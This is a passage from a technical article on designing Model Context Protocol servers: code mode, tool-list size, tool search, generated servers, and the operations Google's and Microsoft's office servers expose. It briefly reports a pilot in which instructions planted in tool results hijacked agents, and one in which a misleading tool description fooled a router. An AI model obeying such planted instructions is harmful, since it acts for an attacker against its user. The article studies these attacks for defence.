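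Quines describes an even more general three-tool design that Stainless has offered. `list_api_endpoints` finds operations, `get_api_endpoint_schema` describes one, and `invoke_api_endpoint` calls it. Reading and deleting both go through `invoke_api_endpoint`, so an administrator who allows or blocks tools only by name can permit the whole API or none of it.

### Searching an API and writing code

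In code mode, the model writes a short program that calls the API, and a separate environment runs it. In *Code Mode*, a post by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, Varda and Pai describe converting MCP tools into a programming interface. They found that agents could then handle more tools, and more complex ones. They suggest this may be because models have seen a lot of real code in training but only a small set of contrived tool calls.

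Cloudflare also built a server that applies the method to its own API. Carey's *Code Mode*, a later post with the same main title, describes the server's two tools, which reach more than 2,500 API endpoints. The model writes code for `search()` to find relevant operations in the OpenAPI specification, then writes code for `execute()` to call them. In Carey's example, a user asks an agent to protect a website against attacks that flood it with traffic. The agent uses four tool calls to search for the relevant endpoints, check which settings they accept, list the site's existing rules and retrieve their configuration.

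For the invented mail service, the model could write this program to find Anna's last email:

```javascript
async () => {
  const found = await api.request({
    method: "GET", path: "/messages?from=Anna&limit=1"
  });
  const message = await api.request({
    method: "GET", path: `/messages/${found[0].id}`
  });
  return { subject: message.subject, text: message.text };
}
```

The program makes two API requests in one tool call. Only the subject and text of the message enter the conversation, so the list of matches never reaches the model. With separate tools, the host would have run the model again between the two requests.

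Cloudflare runs the model's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no file system and no direct internet access by default. According to Cloudflare's documentation, the code receives a function for making requests but not the access credential. This makes it harder for a manipulated program to steal the credential or contact an arbitrary website. The program can still use the API to do harm, for example by sending mail through the request function if the credential permits it.

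An administrator who filters tools by name can only permit or block `run_code` as a whole. The MCP header that gives a gateway the tool's name would contain `run_code` whether the program reads one message or deletes a thousand. Inspecting the code beforehand is unreliable, because a program can assemble a path while it runs. A user who has to approve the call would need to read and understand the program. It is better to put rules in the request function, because every request passes through it with a definite method and path. The access token can also impose limits. On Cloudflare's server, users choose which permissions to grant when they connect, and the server narrows the token to match.

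Stainless uses a similar design, but its server gives the model a code library written for the particular API and a tool that searches its documentation. Clark and Whinnery, in *SDK code mode shows SotA accuracy and performance for agents using APIs* (2026), tested it against three alternatives on the API of Increase, a banking service. A Claude Opus model attempted the same 31 tasks with each server. Completeness measured whether an answer contained all the expected information:

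| Server design | Completeness | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Stainless code mode | 98% | 48.5 s |
| Anthropic's tool search with code | 94% | 68.7 s |
| Cloudflare code mode | 90% | 55.9 s |
| Stainless's three generic tools | 70% | 65.1 s |

Some of the failures would have been hard for a user to notice. One task asked for the total of all payments that mentioned a grant disbursement. There were eight such payments, worth $140,580.12. With Cloudflare's server, the model found five and reported $98,306.02, without any sign that the answer was incomplete.

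The 28-point gap between Stainless's two designs is large, but the four points between first and second place correspond to only about one of the 31 tasks. Stainless ran the comparison itself, and Anthropic has since bought the company. Clark and Whinnery left out servers with one tool per operation, the most common design, saying their weaknesses were already well known. The test therefore doesn't measure how much code mode improves on them.

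Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, made that comparison with three smaller open-weight models. Rai built 12 simulated servers with 42 tools for work such as billing, calendars and customer records, and chose the main analysis before running the final test of 119 tasks. Compared with ordinary tool calls, code mode raised the success rate from 85.7% to 99.2% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 36.1% to 55.5% for Nemotron-3-Nano. For Gemma-4-26B, it rose from 86.6% to 89.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Token use fell by 70% to 90%.

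These gains depended on telling the models what each tool returns. Without that information, two of the three models did worse with code than with ordinary calls. Rai also notes that an earlier comparison of the two approaches, *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026), reported similar savings but also a larger attack surface, meaning more places an attacker could target.

### How much space tool definitions take

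Tool definitions take up part of a model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. MCP does not specify how much of these definitions the host must show the model, but existing implementations include them in full, according to *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*.

Suppose a user connects several servers with 100 tools in total, and each definition takes 400 tokens. The definitions occupy 40,000 tokens, a fifth of a 200,000-token context window, before the user has typed anything. If the host runs the model ten times during a task and includes the full list each time, the model processes 400,000 tokens of definitions. The mail server's six tools would take 2,400 tokens per run, so a single small server rarely causes the problem.

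The assumed size is realistic. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) describes a test collection of 120 tools whose definitions take about 47,300 tokens, or 394 each. Cloudflare estimates that making each operation in its API a separate tool would produce 2,594 tools and take about 1,170,000 tokens, or 451 each. Including only the required parameters would reduce this to about 244,000 tokens, which is still more than some models can accept. *MCP Compression*, from the software company Atlassian, puts the descriptions of a single large server at 10,000 to 17,000 tokens or more.

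### Accuracy with long tool lists

A long list can also make a model choose the wrong tool or call the right one incorrectly. Kate, Pedapati and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LongFuncEval* with 858 questions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool use. For each question, they mixed the correct tool with randomly chosen tools from other questions until the list reached a set length. The shortest lists had 8,192 tokens and an average of 49 tools, and the longest had 120,000 tokens and 741 tools. They also varied the correct tool's position from near the beginning of the list to near the end. They counted an answer as correct if the model made a valid call to the right tool with the right arguments.

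The paper reports that performance fell by between 7% and 85%, excluding Mistral-large. This range is approximate, because the paper's main results table shows losses from about 11% to 89% for the same models. On the simplest set of questions, GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 94% to 76%, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 93% to 22%. Mistral-large fell from 94% to zero and invented function names when given the longest lists. Several models did better when the correct tool came late in a long list.

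These figures are for models from 2024 and early 2025 and should not be used as estimates for current ones. The test also differs from ordinary use because the added tools were random. A model that needs a mail tool can easily rule out one that calculates the area of a triangle, but it is much more likely to confuse `list_messages` with `get_message`. A real tool list could therefore be harder than the test's list even if it is shorter.

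Kate and colleagues also tested how well models find information in long tool results, using replies from a travel-booking API. As the replies grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69% to 64%, while Mistral-large's fell from 72% to 6%. A builder who keeps the tool list short can still overload a model with results. The twenty-message limit on the invented `search_messages` tool helps prevent this, as would returning only the fields the task needs.

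*HumanMCP* (2026) reports smaller losses. It tested three small, inexpensive models, all far from the strongest available that year, on 500 requests at each list length. Accuracy in choosing a tool fell by about ten percentage points as the list grew from 10 tools to 100. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, dropped from 98.4% to 88.2%.

Rai's experiment tested a more recent model with longer tool lists. With ordinary tool calls, Qwen3.8-27B completed nine of ten tasks when it had 42 tools and eight of ten when it had 200. A difference of one task is too small to show a loss of accuracy. Token use and time rose much more clearly, from about 16,000 to 148,000 tokens per task and from an average of 3.4 to 20.5 seconds. With 2,000 tools, the definitions no longer fitted in the context window and every task failed. Code mode still completed nine of ten tasks with 2,000 tools, using about 12,000 tokens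 per task.

These results do not establish a fixed maximum number of tools. For recent models, the space taken up by tool definitions may become a problem before the model has trouble choosing among them, but the evidence for this is thin, coming from one model and ten tasks. Success also depends heavily on the model. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test on real MCP servers that did not vary the number of tools, reports success rates from 40.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 82.2% for Muse Spark. None of these tests covers the strongest models now available.

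### Loading definitions only when needed

Hosts can use much less context by loading most tool definitions only when the model needs them. In this method, called tool search, the model uses a search tool to describe what it needs, and the host adds the matching definitions to the conversation. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports that loading every MCP definition at the start used 40% of the available context. Loading a short summary of the servers instead, with full definitions on demand, reduced this to under 5%.

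*Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of several coding agents and found that they can let the model search for tools instead of loading every definition at the start. Claude Code loads a core set of its 43 tools and lets the model search for the rest. Codex defers tools from MCP servers by default and ranks search results by how well their words match the request. Hermes switches to search if the definitions would otherwise take more than 10% of the context window.

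Search adds another way to fail, because the model can't call a tool that the search misses. Rai measured this with a router, a small model that picked tools from search results before the main model began work. With 42 tools, the router found all the necessary ones in 97.5% of tasks. With larger collections, the search limited the router's performance. The search's recall, the share of needed tools it found, was only 0.65 with 200 tools and 0.44 with 2,000.

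Letting the main model search the full collection after a miss brought success back to nine of ten tasks at both sizes. At 2,000 tools, however, code mode with a router averaged 16.8 seconds per task, compared with 6.0 seconds for code mode alone. In the main test, adding a router to code mode produced no statistically clear improvement for any of the three models.

Tool search saves context space without removing access. If a host defers the definition of `delete_message`, the model can still search for the tool and call it. However, administrators can still largely control tools by name. When Hermes defers definitions, for example, it gives the model a general `tool_call` function, but the host must still send the mail server the real name, such as `delete_message`, which a gateway can block. With a generic or code-based server, the request to the server contains only the general name,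 so a gateway cannot block individual operations by name.

Giving a model only a few tools can still reduce harm. In a small pilot with the Qwen model, Rai planted instructions in tool results and ran each design 108 times. The attack succeeded in 14.8% of runs with ordinary tools, in 9.3% with code mode and in none with the router and code mode combined. The router selected only about 2.4 tools per task, so the tools the attack needed were usually missing. The pilot used only six tasks, and Rai wrote the attacks, so the result does not establish that the combined design is safe.

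The router could also be manipulated. When Rai added one malicious tool with a misleading description, a router based on a general language model selected it in all 39 tasks. Two milder descriptions had no effect on that router. Rai concludes that a router's selection should never count as permission to use a tool, so the administrator still needs separate rules about which calls to allow.

### Faulty descriptions

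A model relies on a tool's description to decide when to call it. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 856 tools on 103 servers and found at least one "smell", a programmers' term for a sign of poor quality, in 97.1% of their descriptions. Such a high share suggests that the definition of a smell is broad. More seriously, 56% of the descriptions did not state the tool's purpose clearly.

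Improving the descriptions raised agents' task completion rate by a median of 5.85 percentage points. This gain is useful, but its size suggests that models can often work out what a poorly described tool does. MCP Playground Online's *97% of MCP Tool Descriptions Are Broken*, a guide based on the study, warns that expanding descriptions indiscriminately can make results worse. Quines advises builders to keep descriptions short, because each additional word leaves less space for the task.

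In code mode, the model writes a program before seeing any results, so it has to know what form they will take. Rai added short notes to the tool descriptions on what each tool returns, such as whether the result is a list and which fields it contains. Without the notes, Gemma's success rate fell from 89.1% to 66.4% and Nemotron's from 55.5% to 16.0%, while Qwen's barely changed. The notes made the descriptions longer but reduced total token use for all three models. Rai wrote the notes by hand and adjusted them using practice tasks, so automatically produced notes might help less.

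Tool descriptions affect safety as well as success. Suppose the mail server's builder described `send_draft` as "Finalises a draft". A model asked to finish a draft might call it and send the message too early, even with no attacker involved. The slightly longer description "Sends a saved draft to its recipients immediately" makes the consequence clear to the model, to an administrator deciding whether to permit the tool, and to a user whom the host asks to approve the call.

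## Generating servers automatically from API descriptions

An API's OpenAPI specification already lists most of what a server with one tool per operation contains, so a program can generate the server from the specification and save the builder most of the work. But then nobody has to decide, for each operation, whether a model should be able to use it. Only about 4.5% of the official servers that Mastouri and colleagues sampled in 2025 were automatically generated.

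### From specification to server

To find out how well generation works, the researchers built a generator called AutoMCP. Its basic version works in five steps:

1. It reads the specification, detects which version of OpenAPI the file follows, and finds the base URL, the address with which every request begins.
2. It normalises the specification. OpenAPI files often define a structure once and refer to it elsewhere, so AutoMCP copies each definition to the places that need it. It also fixes common faults, such as two operations with the same identifier.
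3. It extracts the login method, such as an API key or OAuth, and writes a settings file with blank entries for the credentials. For OAuth, it adds a small program that handles the login.
4. For each operation, it creates an input schema and a handler, the function that sends the API request. It then registers them as a tool.
5. It saves the result as a Python program. The user only has to fill in the credentials.

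The invented mail service's specification might describe deletion like this:

```yaml
/messages/{id}:
  delete:
    operationId: delete_message
    summary: Deletes a message
    parameters:
      - name: id
        in: path
        required: true
        schema: { type: string }
```

In simplified form, a generator would turn it into this tool:

```python
@mcp.tool(name="delete_message", description="Deletes a message")
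def delete_message(id: str):
    reply = requests.delete(
        f"{BASE_URL}/messages/{id}",
        headers={"Authorization": f"Bearer {TOKEN}"},
    )
    return reply.text
```

AutoMCP would treat `GET /messages` the same way. The mail service would get six tools, including the send and delete tools that the builder in the first section left out.

### The test on 77 APIs

Mastouri and colleagues ran the basic version on the specifications of 77 APIs, which list 8,890 operations, and tested a sample of 2,190. For APIs with at most 20 operations, they tried to call every operation. For larger APIs, they chose operations that covered the HTTP methods, login methods and parameter types in each part of the API. They skipped operations that needed a paid subscription or an account they could not get.

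Claude made the calls, following prompts that named the tool and supplied valid inputs. A call counted as successful only if the API accepted it and the researchers could confirm its effect, for example by checking that a deleted item was gone. Of the 2,190 calls, 1,666 (76%) succeeded.

Every sampled call worked on 59 of the 77 APIs. On most of the other 18, all or nearly all calls failed, because a single fault in a specification can break every tool. GitHub and the payment company Stripe together account for 232 of the 524 failures, so the 76% depends heavily on how many operations the researchers sampled from a few large APIs.

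They traced the failures to five kinds of defect. Some APIs had more than one, so the rows overlap:

| Defect in the specification | APIs | Calls affected | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login method missing or wrong | 8 | 416 | Apaleo: no address for obtaining an access token |
| Base URL missing or incomplete | 7 | 149 | ADP: an unfilled placeholder instead of an address |
| Required header or token prefix not listed | 5 | 121 | Notion: no mention of a required version header |
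| Operation wrongly marked as needing no login | 2 | 24 | Notion: retrieving a page |
| Wrong parameter type | 1 | 4 | GitLab: a project identifier listed as a whole number instead of text |

These defects usually make a server useless rather than dangerous. For example, if a specification wrongly marks an operation as public, the handler sends no credential and the API refuses the request.

### Automatic repair

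AutoMCP's repair component, SpecFix, compares a specification with the API's documentation. It extracts the documentation's text with an automated browser, then applies six fixed rules to find mismatches, such as documentation that mentions a login when the specification lists none. GPT-4.1 checks whether each mismatch is real and, if so, writes the smallest correction it can. An ordinary program then inserts the correction into the specification.

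SpecFix targets only the first three types of defect in the table, because the other two show up only when the API is running. It found 19 of the 20 such defects that caused the failures and raised one false alarm. Of its 19 repairs, 16 were correct. One of the incorrect repairs replaced a custom identity header with a standard token. In the other two, the documentation contained no usable address, and the model inserted a placeholder base URL instead of leaving the defect unrepaired.

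The placeholder only made the calls fail. A plausible but wrong address could be worse, because the handler attaches the user's credential to every request and would send it to whoever runs that address. The base URL is therefore worth checking by hand after an automatic repair.

After the repairs, 2,063 of the 2,190 calls worked (94.2%), and the number of APIs on which every call worked rose from 59 to 67. SpecFix also broke ten working calls on three APIs because it had inferred from the documentation that some operations always required a login, when they were public or required one only under certain conditions. The 94.2% may be slightly too high, since the reported total implies 397 recovered calls but the results for individual APIs add up to 388. Using 388 and subtracting the ten broken calls would give about 93%.

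Repairing a specification also increases what an agent can do. All 81 sampled GitHub calls failed before the repair and worked after it. A builder who repairs a specification without choosing which operations to expose may turn a server that does nothing into one that can reach more than a thousand operations.

Some commercial generators have the builder supply information that specifications often get wrong. *OpenAPI schema targets*, a guide to Amazon's AgentCore Gateway, requires a valid base URL and has the builder set up the login separately from the specification. The gateway therefore doesn't rely on the specification for the login method, the most common source of failure in the test.

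### Filtering out operations that builders usually omit

AutoMCP can also reduce the number of tools, using the omission rates from the researchers' comparison of 42 APIs. They picked out categories whose omission rate was in the top quarter, either as an average of APIs or across all operations pooled. This gave six categories, but AutoMCP removes an operation only if all its labels are among them:

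```text
remove an operation if every label it has is one of these:
    authentication, authorization, settings, user management,
    deprecated, destructive
```

For example, AutoMCP keeps `DELETE /databases/{id}`, which deletes a whole database, because one of its labels, "data and storage", is not on the list, although its other label is "destructive". It removes `DELETE /roles/{id}` because both of that operation's labels, "destructive" and "authorization", are on the list. The researchers designed the rule this way to preserve operations that serve a commonly exposed purpose. An agent could therefore lose the ability to delete a role but still be able to delete a database, even though deleting a database would usually do more harm.

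An operation that deletes an encryption key could also remain, because none of the six categories covers key management. `POST /drafts/{id}/send` in the mail service would remain too, because none of them covers outbound operations.

The paper does not make entirely clear which labels count toward keeping an operation. Nearly every deletion takes a parameter, and the researchers have a label for taking one, so counting every label would keep almost all deletions. The filter removed 1,636 operations, so the researchers must have ignored some labels. They do not report how many of the removed operations were deletions.

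After filtering, AutoMCP merges each operation that lists items with the one that retrieves a single item, which is the most common merging pattern on official servers. The researchers tested 232 operations affected by merging, and all still worked.

| Stage | Tools for all 77 APIs | Median per API |
|---|---|---|
| One tool per operation | 8,890 | 73 |
| After filtering | 7,254 | 60 |
| After filtering and merging | 6,768 | 49 |

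These reductions are modest compared with those human builders make. For GitHub's API, the number of tools fell from 1,114 to 789, while the company's official server had 51. At 400 tokens per definition, 789 tools would still exceed a 200,000-token context window.

Mastouri and colleagues did not test whether the reduced set is safer or whether models perform better with it. Their prompts told Claude which tool to call, so it never had to choose one from the list.

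### The dispute over automatic conversion

FastMCP, an open-source framework for building MCP servers, can generate a server from an API description. Its documentation recommends conversion for prototypes and as a starting point, but warns that models do "significantly better" with carefully designed servers than with converted ones, especially when the API is complex. FastMCP's creator, Jeremiah Lowin, argues in *Your MCP Server is Bad and You Should Feel Bad* (2025) that a server should be designed for agents as a product in its own right, but he also discusses starting from a REST API as a practical first step.

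Gomes (2025), in *Auto-generating MCP Servers from OpenAPI Schemas*, gives several reasons for the objection, drawing on the database company Neon's server. One is that models choose badly from long lists of similar tools. Another is that they struggle to work out which optional parameters to combine for a task. The third is that an API offers small steps, such as updating a field, while users ask for whole tasks, such as setting up a new customer.

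Gomes still recommends generating a server first to save time, then removing most of the tools, rewriting the remaining descriptions to explain when to use each one, and adding tools that carry out common tasks in several steps. Neon's own server has tools of this kind for running and testing changes to a database's structure.

Haidar (2025) defends generation in *Generating MCP servers from OpenAPI*. Haidar works at Speakeasy, which sells a generator and had used it to produce more than 50 servers for customers. Haidar argues that OpenAPI gets blamed for the faults of the APIs it describes, and that a focused API would produce a focused server. Haidar also recommends keeping exclusions and descriptions for models in the specification, or in a separate file that modifies it, rather than in the generated code, where builders would have to repeat their changes each time they regenerate the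 server. Keeping exclusions in one file could also save a security reviewer from searching the code for them.

Haidar quotes Gomes's advice to remove most generated tools and says Speakeasy follows it, so their positions are closer than the dispute suggests. Haidar gives the example of a shop whose server keeps the operations for browsing products, creating carts and setting addresses, but drops those for logins, user management and payments. A person makes this selection by considering what the server is for, which AutoMCP's filter cannot do. Haidar and Gomes still disagree about how much a builder should redesign the remaining tools.

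The arguments from Haidar, Gomes and FastMCP's documentation are based on experience. None of these sources reports a test comparing generated servers with carefully designed ones, so the size of any advantage is unknown. FastMCP's warning deserves some weight because it discourages heavy use of one of the framework's own features. Speakeasy, by contrast, has a commercial interest in generation.

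*DADL* (2026) raises a different objection, that a server generated by AutoMCP has the same operating overhead as a handwritten one. Someone still has to deploy it and update its dependencies, and each tool definition takes up just as much of the model's context window.

### What current generators expose by default

Server generators often expose every API operation by default, even when their makers recommend being selective. FastMCP, the hosting feature described in Microsoft's *Configure App Service built-in MCP (preview)*, the generator covered by Speakeasy's *Customize Tools*, and an open-source generator from DoorDash all do this. Google Cloud's Apigee also builds its tool list from the operations in the specification.

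Other tools expose fewer operations by default. The software company Progress leaves out operations that write data so that builders don't expose them by accident. AWS's *Amazon API Gateway REST API stages as targets* describes a method that exposes no operations until the builder lists the ones to include.

| Generator | Exposed by default | How the builder can change this |
|---|---|---|
| FastMCP | Every operation | Exclude operations by method, path or tag |
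| Microsoft App Service | Every operation | List the permitted operations |
| Speakeasy | Every operation | Disable individual operations |
| DoorDash | Every operation | Reverse the default with one setting |
| Progress | GET, but not POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE | Permit writes by path and method |
| AWS API Gateway targets | Nothing | List the permitted paths and methods |

Another Microsoft product, Azure API Management, instead requires the builder to select the operations when creating the server. A company's general advice on agents is therefore a poor guide to which operations one of its generators exposes.

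App Service's default setting also automatically turns any operation later added to the specification into a tool. A developer might add `DELETE /customers/{id}` for an internal administration screen and thereby let every connected agent delete customers. If the builder had listed the permitted operations, the new one would stay hidden from agents until someone added it to the list.

The order of the rules can matter too, because in both FastMCP and Progress the first rule that matches an operation decides what happens to it. An example in Progress's documentation puts a general ban on writes before an exception for creating orders, so by the page's own explanation the exception would never take effect, and the server would expose too little. In FastMCP, putting a broad rule that creates tools before a narrow exclusion would expose the operation the builder meant to exclude.

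Generators can also mislabel the tools they create. App Service derives tool annotations from the HTTP method and marks every POST operation as not destructive. A POST operation that empties a mailbox would get this label, and so would `POST /drafts/{id}/send`, even though nobody can recall the email once it is sent. Speakeasy is more cautious and treats a tool as potentially destructive unless the builder says otherwise.

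### Starting with read operations

Tadata makes a tool that converts applications built with the Python framework FastAPI into MCP servers. Tadata's *Best Practices* advises builders to prefer GET operations and to leave out PUT and DELETE unless absolutely necessary, because a model could damage data by mistake. This is a sensible starting point because a builder can add write operations one at a time as users need them, but it does little to keep data confidential.

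Following the advice on PUT and DELETE would also leave some of the most serious actions exposed. In the mail service, it would remove `DELETE /messages/{id}` and the fairly harmless `PUT /drafts/{id}` but keep `POST /drafts/{id}/send`. Progress's default would remove all three and `POST /drafts`, so the builder would have to add an exception to let the agent write drafts.

Such exceptions need exact paths. AWS lets builders use a wildcard that matches every path with a given prefix, so permitting POST on `/drafts/*` would also let the agent send mail. Permitting POST on `/drafts` alone would let it create a draft but not send it.

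## What servers for email, calendars, customer records and documents let an agent do

Google and Microsoft both run MCP servers for their own office products, so the company that owns the API also chooses which operations agents get. Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) announced on 24 November that its servers for Gmail, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides, Calendar, Chat and Tasks were generally available. Microsoft's servers, which include Work IQ Mail, Work IQ Calendar and Work IQ Teams, are in preview, and *Work IQ MCP overview (preview)* describes them as not meant for production use. Work IQ Mail has a tool for each kind of action, while Microsoft's generic server has ten tools and reaches mail and calendars by path.

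### What the servers offer

The table's rows for Calendar, Drive, Docs and Chat are based on *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (Smith, 2026), which compares Google's servers with the APIs behind them. The Gmail row follows Google's setup guide as it stood on 29 November 2026, and the last row follows Microsoft's *Work IQ Mail reference (preview)*.

| Server | Search and read | Create and change | Send or share | Delete | Who can block it | Status and date |
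|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Threads, messages, drafts, labels, filters | Drafts, labels, filters | Send, reply, forward | Move to Trash and back | Workspace administrator | Available, 29 Nov 2026 |
| Google Calendar | Events, suggested meeting times | Events, replies to invitations | No sharing of calendars | Events | Workspace administrator | Available, 26 Nov 2026 |
| Google Drive | Files, including downloads | Files, folders, copies, new revisions | No sharing of files | None listed | Workspace administrator | Available, 26 Nov 2026 |
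| Google Docs | Documents | Any edit, or suggested edits | None listed | Text within a document | Workspace administrator | Available, 26 Nov 2026 |
| Google Chat | Messages | None listed | Messages | None listed | Workspace administrator | Available, 26 Nov 2026 |
| Work IQ Mail | Messages, sent mail | Drafts, message properties | Send, send a draft, reply, reply to all | Messages | Microsoft 365 administrator | Preview, undated |

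Smith found that the servers for Docs, Slides and Tasks expose nearly everything in their APIs, while those for Gmail and Drive expose much less of theirs. For example, an agent can create a report in Drive but can't move it to the right folder or share it with colleagues.

### How the Gmail server gained sending

The Gmail server originally had no tool for sending mail. In August 2026, Google's guide listed nine tools for searching and reading threads, creating and listing drafts, and listing, adding and removing labels. By 29 November the guide listed 30, including `send_message`, `reply`, `forward` and `update_draft`. Kowalski (2026) reported the sending tools on 27 November in *Google documents seven new Gmail MCP operations*.

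It is unclear who can use the tools for sending, replying, forwarding and editing drafts. Smith, writing a day before Kowalski, reports that they "require partner access and aren't generally available", quoting Google's page on quotas. The guide of 29 November lists the same tools without that restriction. Google may have lifted it in the three days between the two accounts, or the guide may leave it out. Smith adds that Anthropic's Google Workspace connector for Claude already advertised sending, replying and forwarding. If the restriction still applies, a large AI company's agent can send a user's email, while an independent developer's agent with the same permissions from the same user can only leave drafts.

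An organisation can settle this for its own agents by checking the tool list the server returns to its host, but it would need to check more than once. Google runs these servers itself, and it presents automatic improvements as an advantage for agents that discover their tools at runtime. An administrator who approved nine tools in August could therefore find 30 in November, though no one had installed an update. However, the newer setup instructions ask for more permissions than the old ones, so an existing connection may not be able to use every new tool.

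Another addition, `create_filter`, makes a rule for mail that arrives later, so a mistake could go on misfiling messages long after the conversation has ended. The new tools for Trash and Spam may add less than they appear to. Google's *MCP Reference* for the earlier Gmail server lists Trash and Spam among the system labels that a caller could use by their identifiers, so an agent could apparently already move a message out of the inbox by relabelling it. An administrator who searched the tool list for the word "delete" would have missed this.

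### What the user gains and loses when an agent can send

Suppose a user asks an agent to tell ten customers about a new delivery date. With the Gmail server of August 2026, the agent would write ten drafts. The user would open each one in Gmail, see the recipient and text, and send it. No email would go out until the user sent it, so the customers would have to wait if the user was away.

That version also couldn't edit a draft. If the user asked for a change, the agent had to create a second draft and leave the first behind, as Smith notes. After a few rounds of changes to ten emails, the drafts folder would hold several versions of each, and the user might send an old one. The `update_draft` tool removes this problem for anyone who has access to it.

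With the November version, Google puts an approval step in the server. When the model calls a sensitive tool, the server sends the host a form, the host shows it to the user, and the server proceeds only if the user approves. Google's examples are sending emails, modifying shared calendar events, updating or trashing files, and accessing shared data. The user in the example would still make ten decisions but could make them without leaving the AI application. However, the form shows only what the server includes and the host displays, whereas in Gmail the user sees the whole email before sending it.

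Some hosts can't display these forms, so Google runs a second address for each server that uses them. This fallback offers only the tools and results that work without a form under the default policy. Google gives sending as an example of an action that needs approval, so the fallback may not include `send_message`. Two people in the same company could therefore connect their AI applications to the Gmail server and get different tool lists.

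Work IQ Mail sends email more directly. Its reference describes `sendMail` (long prefix omitted) as sending an email as the signed-in user, and mentions no approval for individual messages. In Microsoft's overview, the user tests a new connection by asking the agent to send an email and clicking "Allow" at the tool's connection prompt. The email arrives a few moments later. A host could still ask the user before sending each message, but the server's documentation doesn't guarantee that it will.

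This design suits work that has to continue while the user is away, such as answering routine questions overnight. However, the user no longer reviews each message before the agent sends it, and an email sent to the wrong customer can't be discarded like a draft.

The four sending tools in Work IQ Mail also differ in how easily a gateway can check them:

| Tool | What the call must contain | Can a gateway see the recipient? |
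|---|---|---|
| `sendMail` | Recipients, subject and text | Yes |
| `sendDraft` | The draft's identifier | No |
| `reply` | The original message's identifier | No |
| `replyAll` | The original message's identifier | No |

An administrator who wants agents to write only to colleagues could permit `sendMail` with a rule on the recipients' addresses and block the other three. The `reply` tool may send messages to people other than the original sender, because it accepts "message overrides" and Microsoft's reference does not list which parts of the message these can change.

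Any rule based on these names needs regular checking. Microsoft warns that it may rename tools and parameters during the preview, and advises against hard-coding them. As with new paths, a list of permitted names is safer than a list of blocked ones, because a renamed tool would no longer match its entry on the blocked list.

The user's Sent Items folder may omit messages the agent sent, because `sendMail` saves a copy there by default but a call can turn this off. Microsoft's overview describes a better record in Microsoft Defender, the company's security product, where administrators can see which tools agents called, with what parameters and outcome.

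Neither company gives a reason for its choice about sending. Google's guide says that a draft lets the user review an email and send it from Gmail, but not why the first version was limited to drafts or why Google later added sending. Microsoft's overview says the company tests its servers for accuracy, latency and reliability, but these tests don't address whether an agent should be able to send email.

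### Calendars, chats and documents

Google's early caution about sending applied only to email. Google's *New* (2026), the post that opened the servers to developers on 1 May, already listed sending replies among the Chat server's abilities, so an agent that could only draft an email to a colleague could send the same colleague a chat message.

An agent can also use calendar tools to send information to other people. The `create_event` tool takes a title, times and attendees, according to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*. If an attendee works outside the organization, the event can send that person text much as an email would. This isn't clear from the tool's name, so an administrator looking for outbound operations has to read what each tool accepts.

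Deleting an event and declining it are easy to confuse. Google's *MCP Reference* for Calendar tells the model to use `respond_to_event`, not `delete_event`, when the user wants to cancel or decline a meeting, for example by saying "cancel my next meeting". Ambiguous requests then go to the tool that leaves the event in place, but only if the model follows the description.

It is less clear what the Drive server can do than the table suggests. Google's May post listed "permissions management" among its features, but Smith found in November that it could not share files. The phrase might refer only to viewing permissions. Smith also found no tool for moving files to the trash, yet Google's guide lists this as an action that needs the user's approval, and Smith reports that Anthropic's connector can do it. Drive may therefore have some tools that only partners can use, as Gmail does or did.

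Google Docs takes the opposite approach to Drive. Its API has an operation called `batchUpdate`, which applies a list of edits to a document, and Smith found that the server accepts any edit in that list. An agent can therefore use the same operation to add a sentence or remove every page. The server also supports suggestion mode, which presents edits as proposals for someone to accept or reject. This is the closest equivalent to an email draft, but it is optional, so the model can also edit the text directly. If outsiders can already open the document, they can see whatever the agent writes there without any sharing operation.

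### How servers limit the data they return

A builder can limit the data each operation returns as well as which operations are exposed. In the earlier Gmail server, `search_threads` returned the subject, sender, recipients and a snippet of each message. The model had to call `get_thread` to get the full text. Because these were separate tools, an administrator could allow searching and block the retrieval of full messages, although a snippet can contain an entire short email.

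Other limits are arguments that the model sets. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* for Gmail describes a setting on `list_drafts` that leaves out "sensitive content like subject and body". Without this setting, the tool returns the full content. In Work IQ Mail, the model can use `select` to specify which fields to return and `top` to set the number of results. These options save space in the context window when the model uses them well, but they give little protection against prompt injection because a manipulated model can request everything.

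For the invented mail service, a builder could choose among these limits:

| Limit | Who sets it | What a manipulated model could still read |
|---|---|---|
| An optional `limit` argument | The model | Every message, in one call |
| A maximum of 20 messages per call | The server builder | Every message, in repeated calls |
| Only sender, date and subject | The server builder | Those three fields of every message |
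| Only the folder "Customer questions" | The server builder | Every message in that folder |

If each call returns at most 20 messages, reading 1,000 takes at least 50 calls. This gives a gateway more chances to detect a leak, though it doesn't prevent one. The folder limit holds however many calls the model makes, as long as the builder applies it to every tool. If the search tool checks the folder but the tool that returns one message by its identifier does not, the model could still open a message in another folder.

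According to Smith, the Gmail server can't download attachments. Work IQ Mail has no tool named for attachments, but its search covers their contents, so an agent can use it to check whether an attachment mentions a particular word. Its `getMessage` tool also takes an `expand` argument, which in Microsoft's query format is used to request related data along with the item. The lack of an attachment tool is therefore poor evidence that an agent can't access attachments.

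A limit on one server may not apply to another that reaches the same data. Microsoft's Work IQ Copilot server searches documents, spreadsheets, sites and email across Microsoft 365. In the server's description, Microsoft instructs the model to use it for any request that the organisation's content could plausibly answer, unless a more specific tool exists. If an administrator blocked Work IQ Mail to keep agents out of the mailbox but left Work IQ Copilot on, the model might find the same emails through the broader server. Google's documentation also lists a Universal Search server that covers Workspace, so an administrator there would need to check for the same gap.

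Google said in its November announcement that its MCP tools return "synthesized summaries" instead of raw data to reduce token costs and delays. Any gain in confidentiality would be a side effect. The description can't apply to every tool, since `get_thread` fetches full messages.

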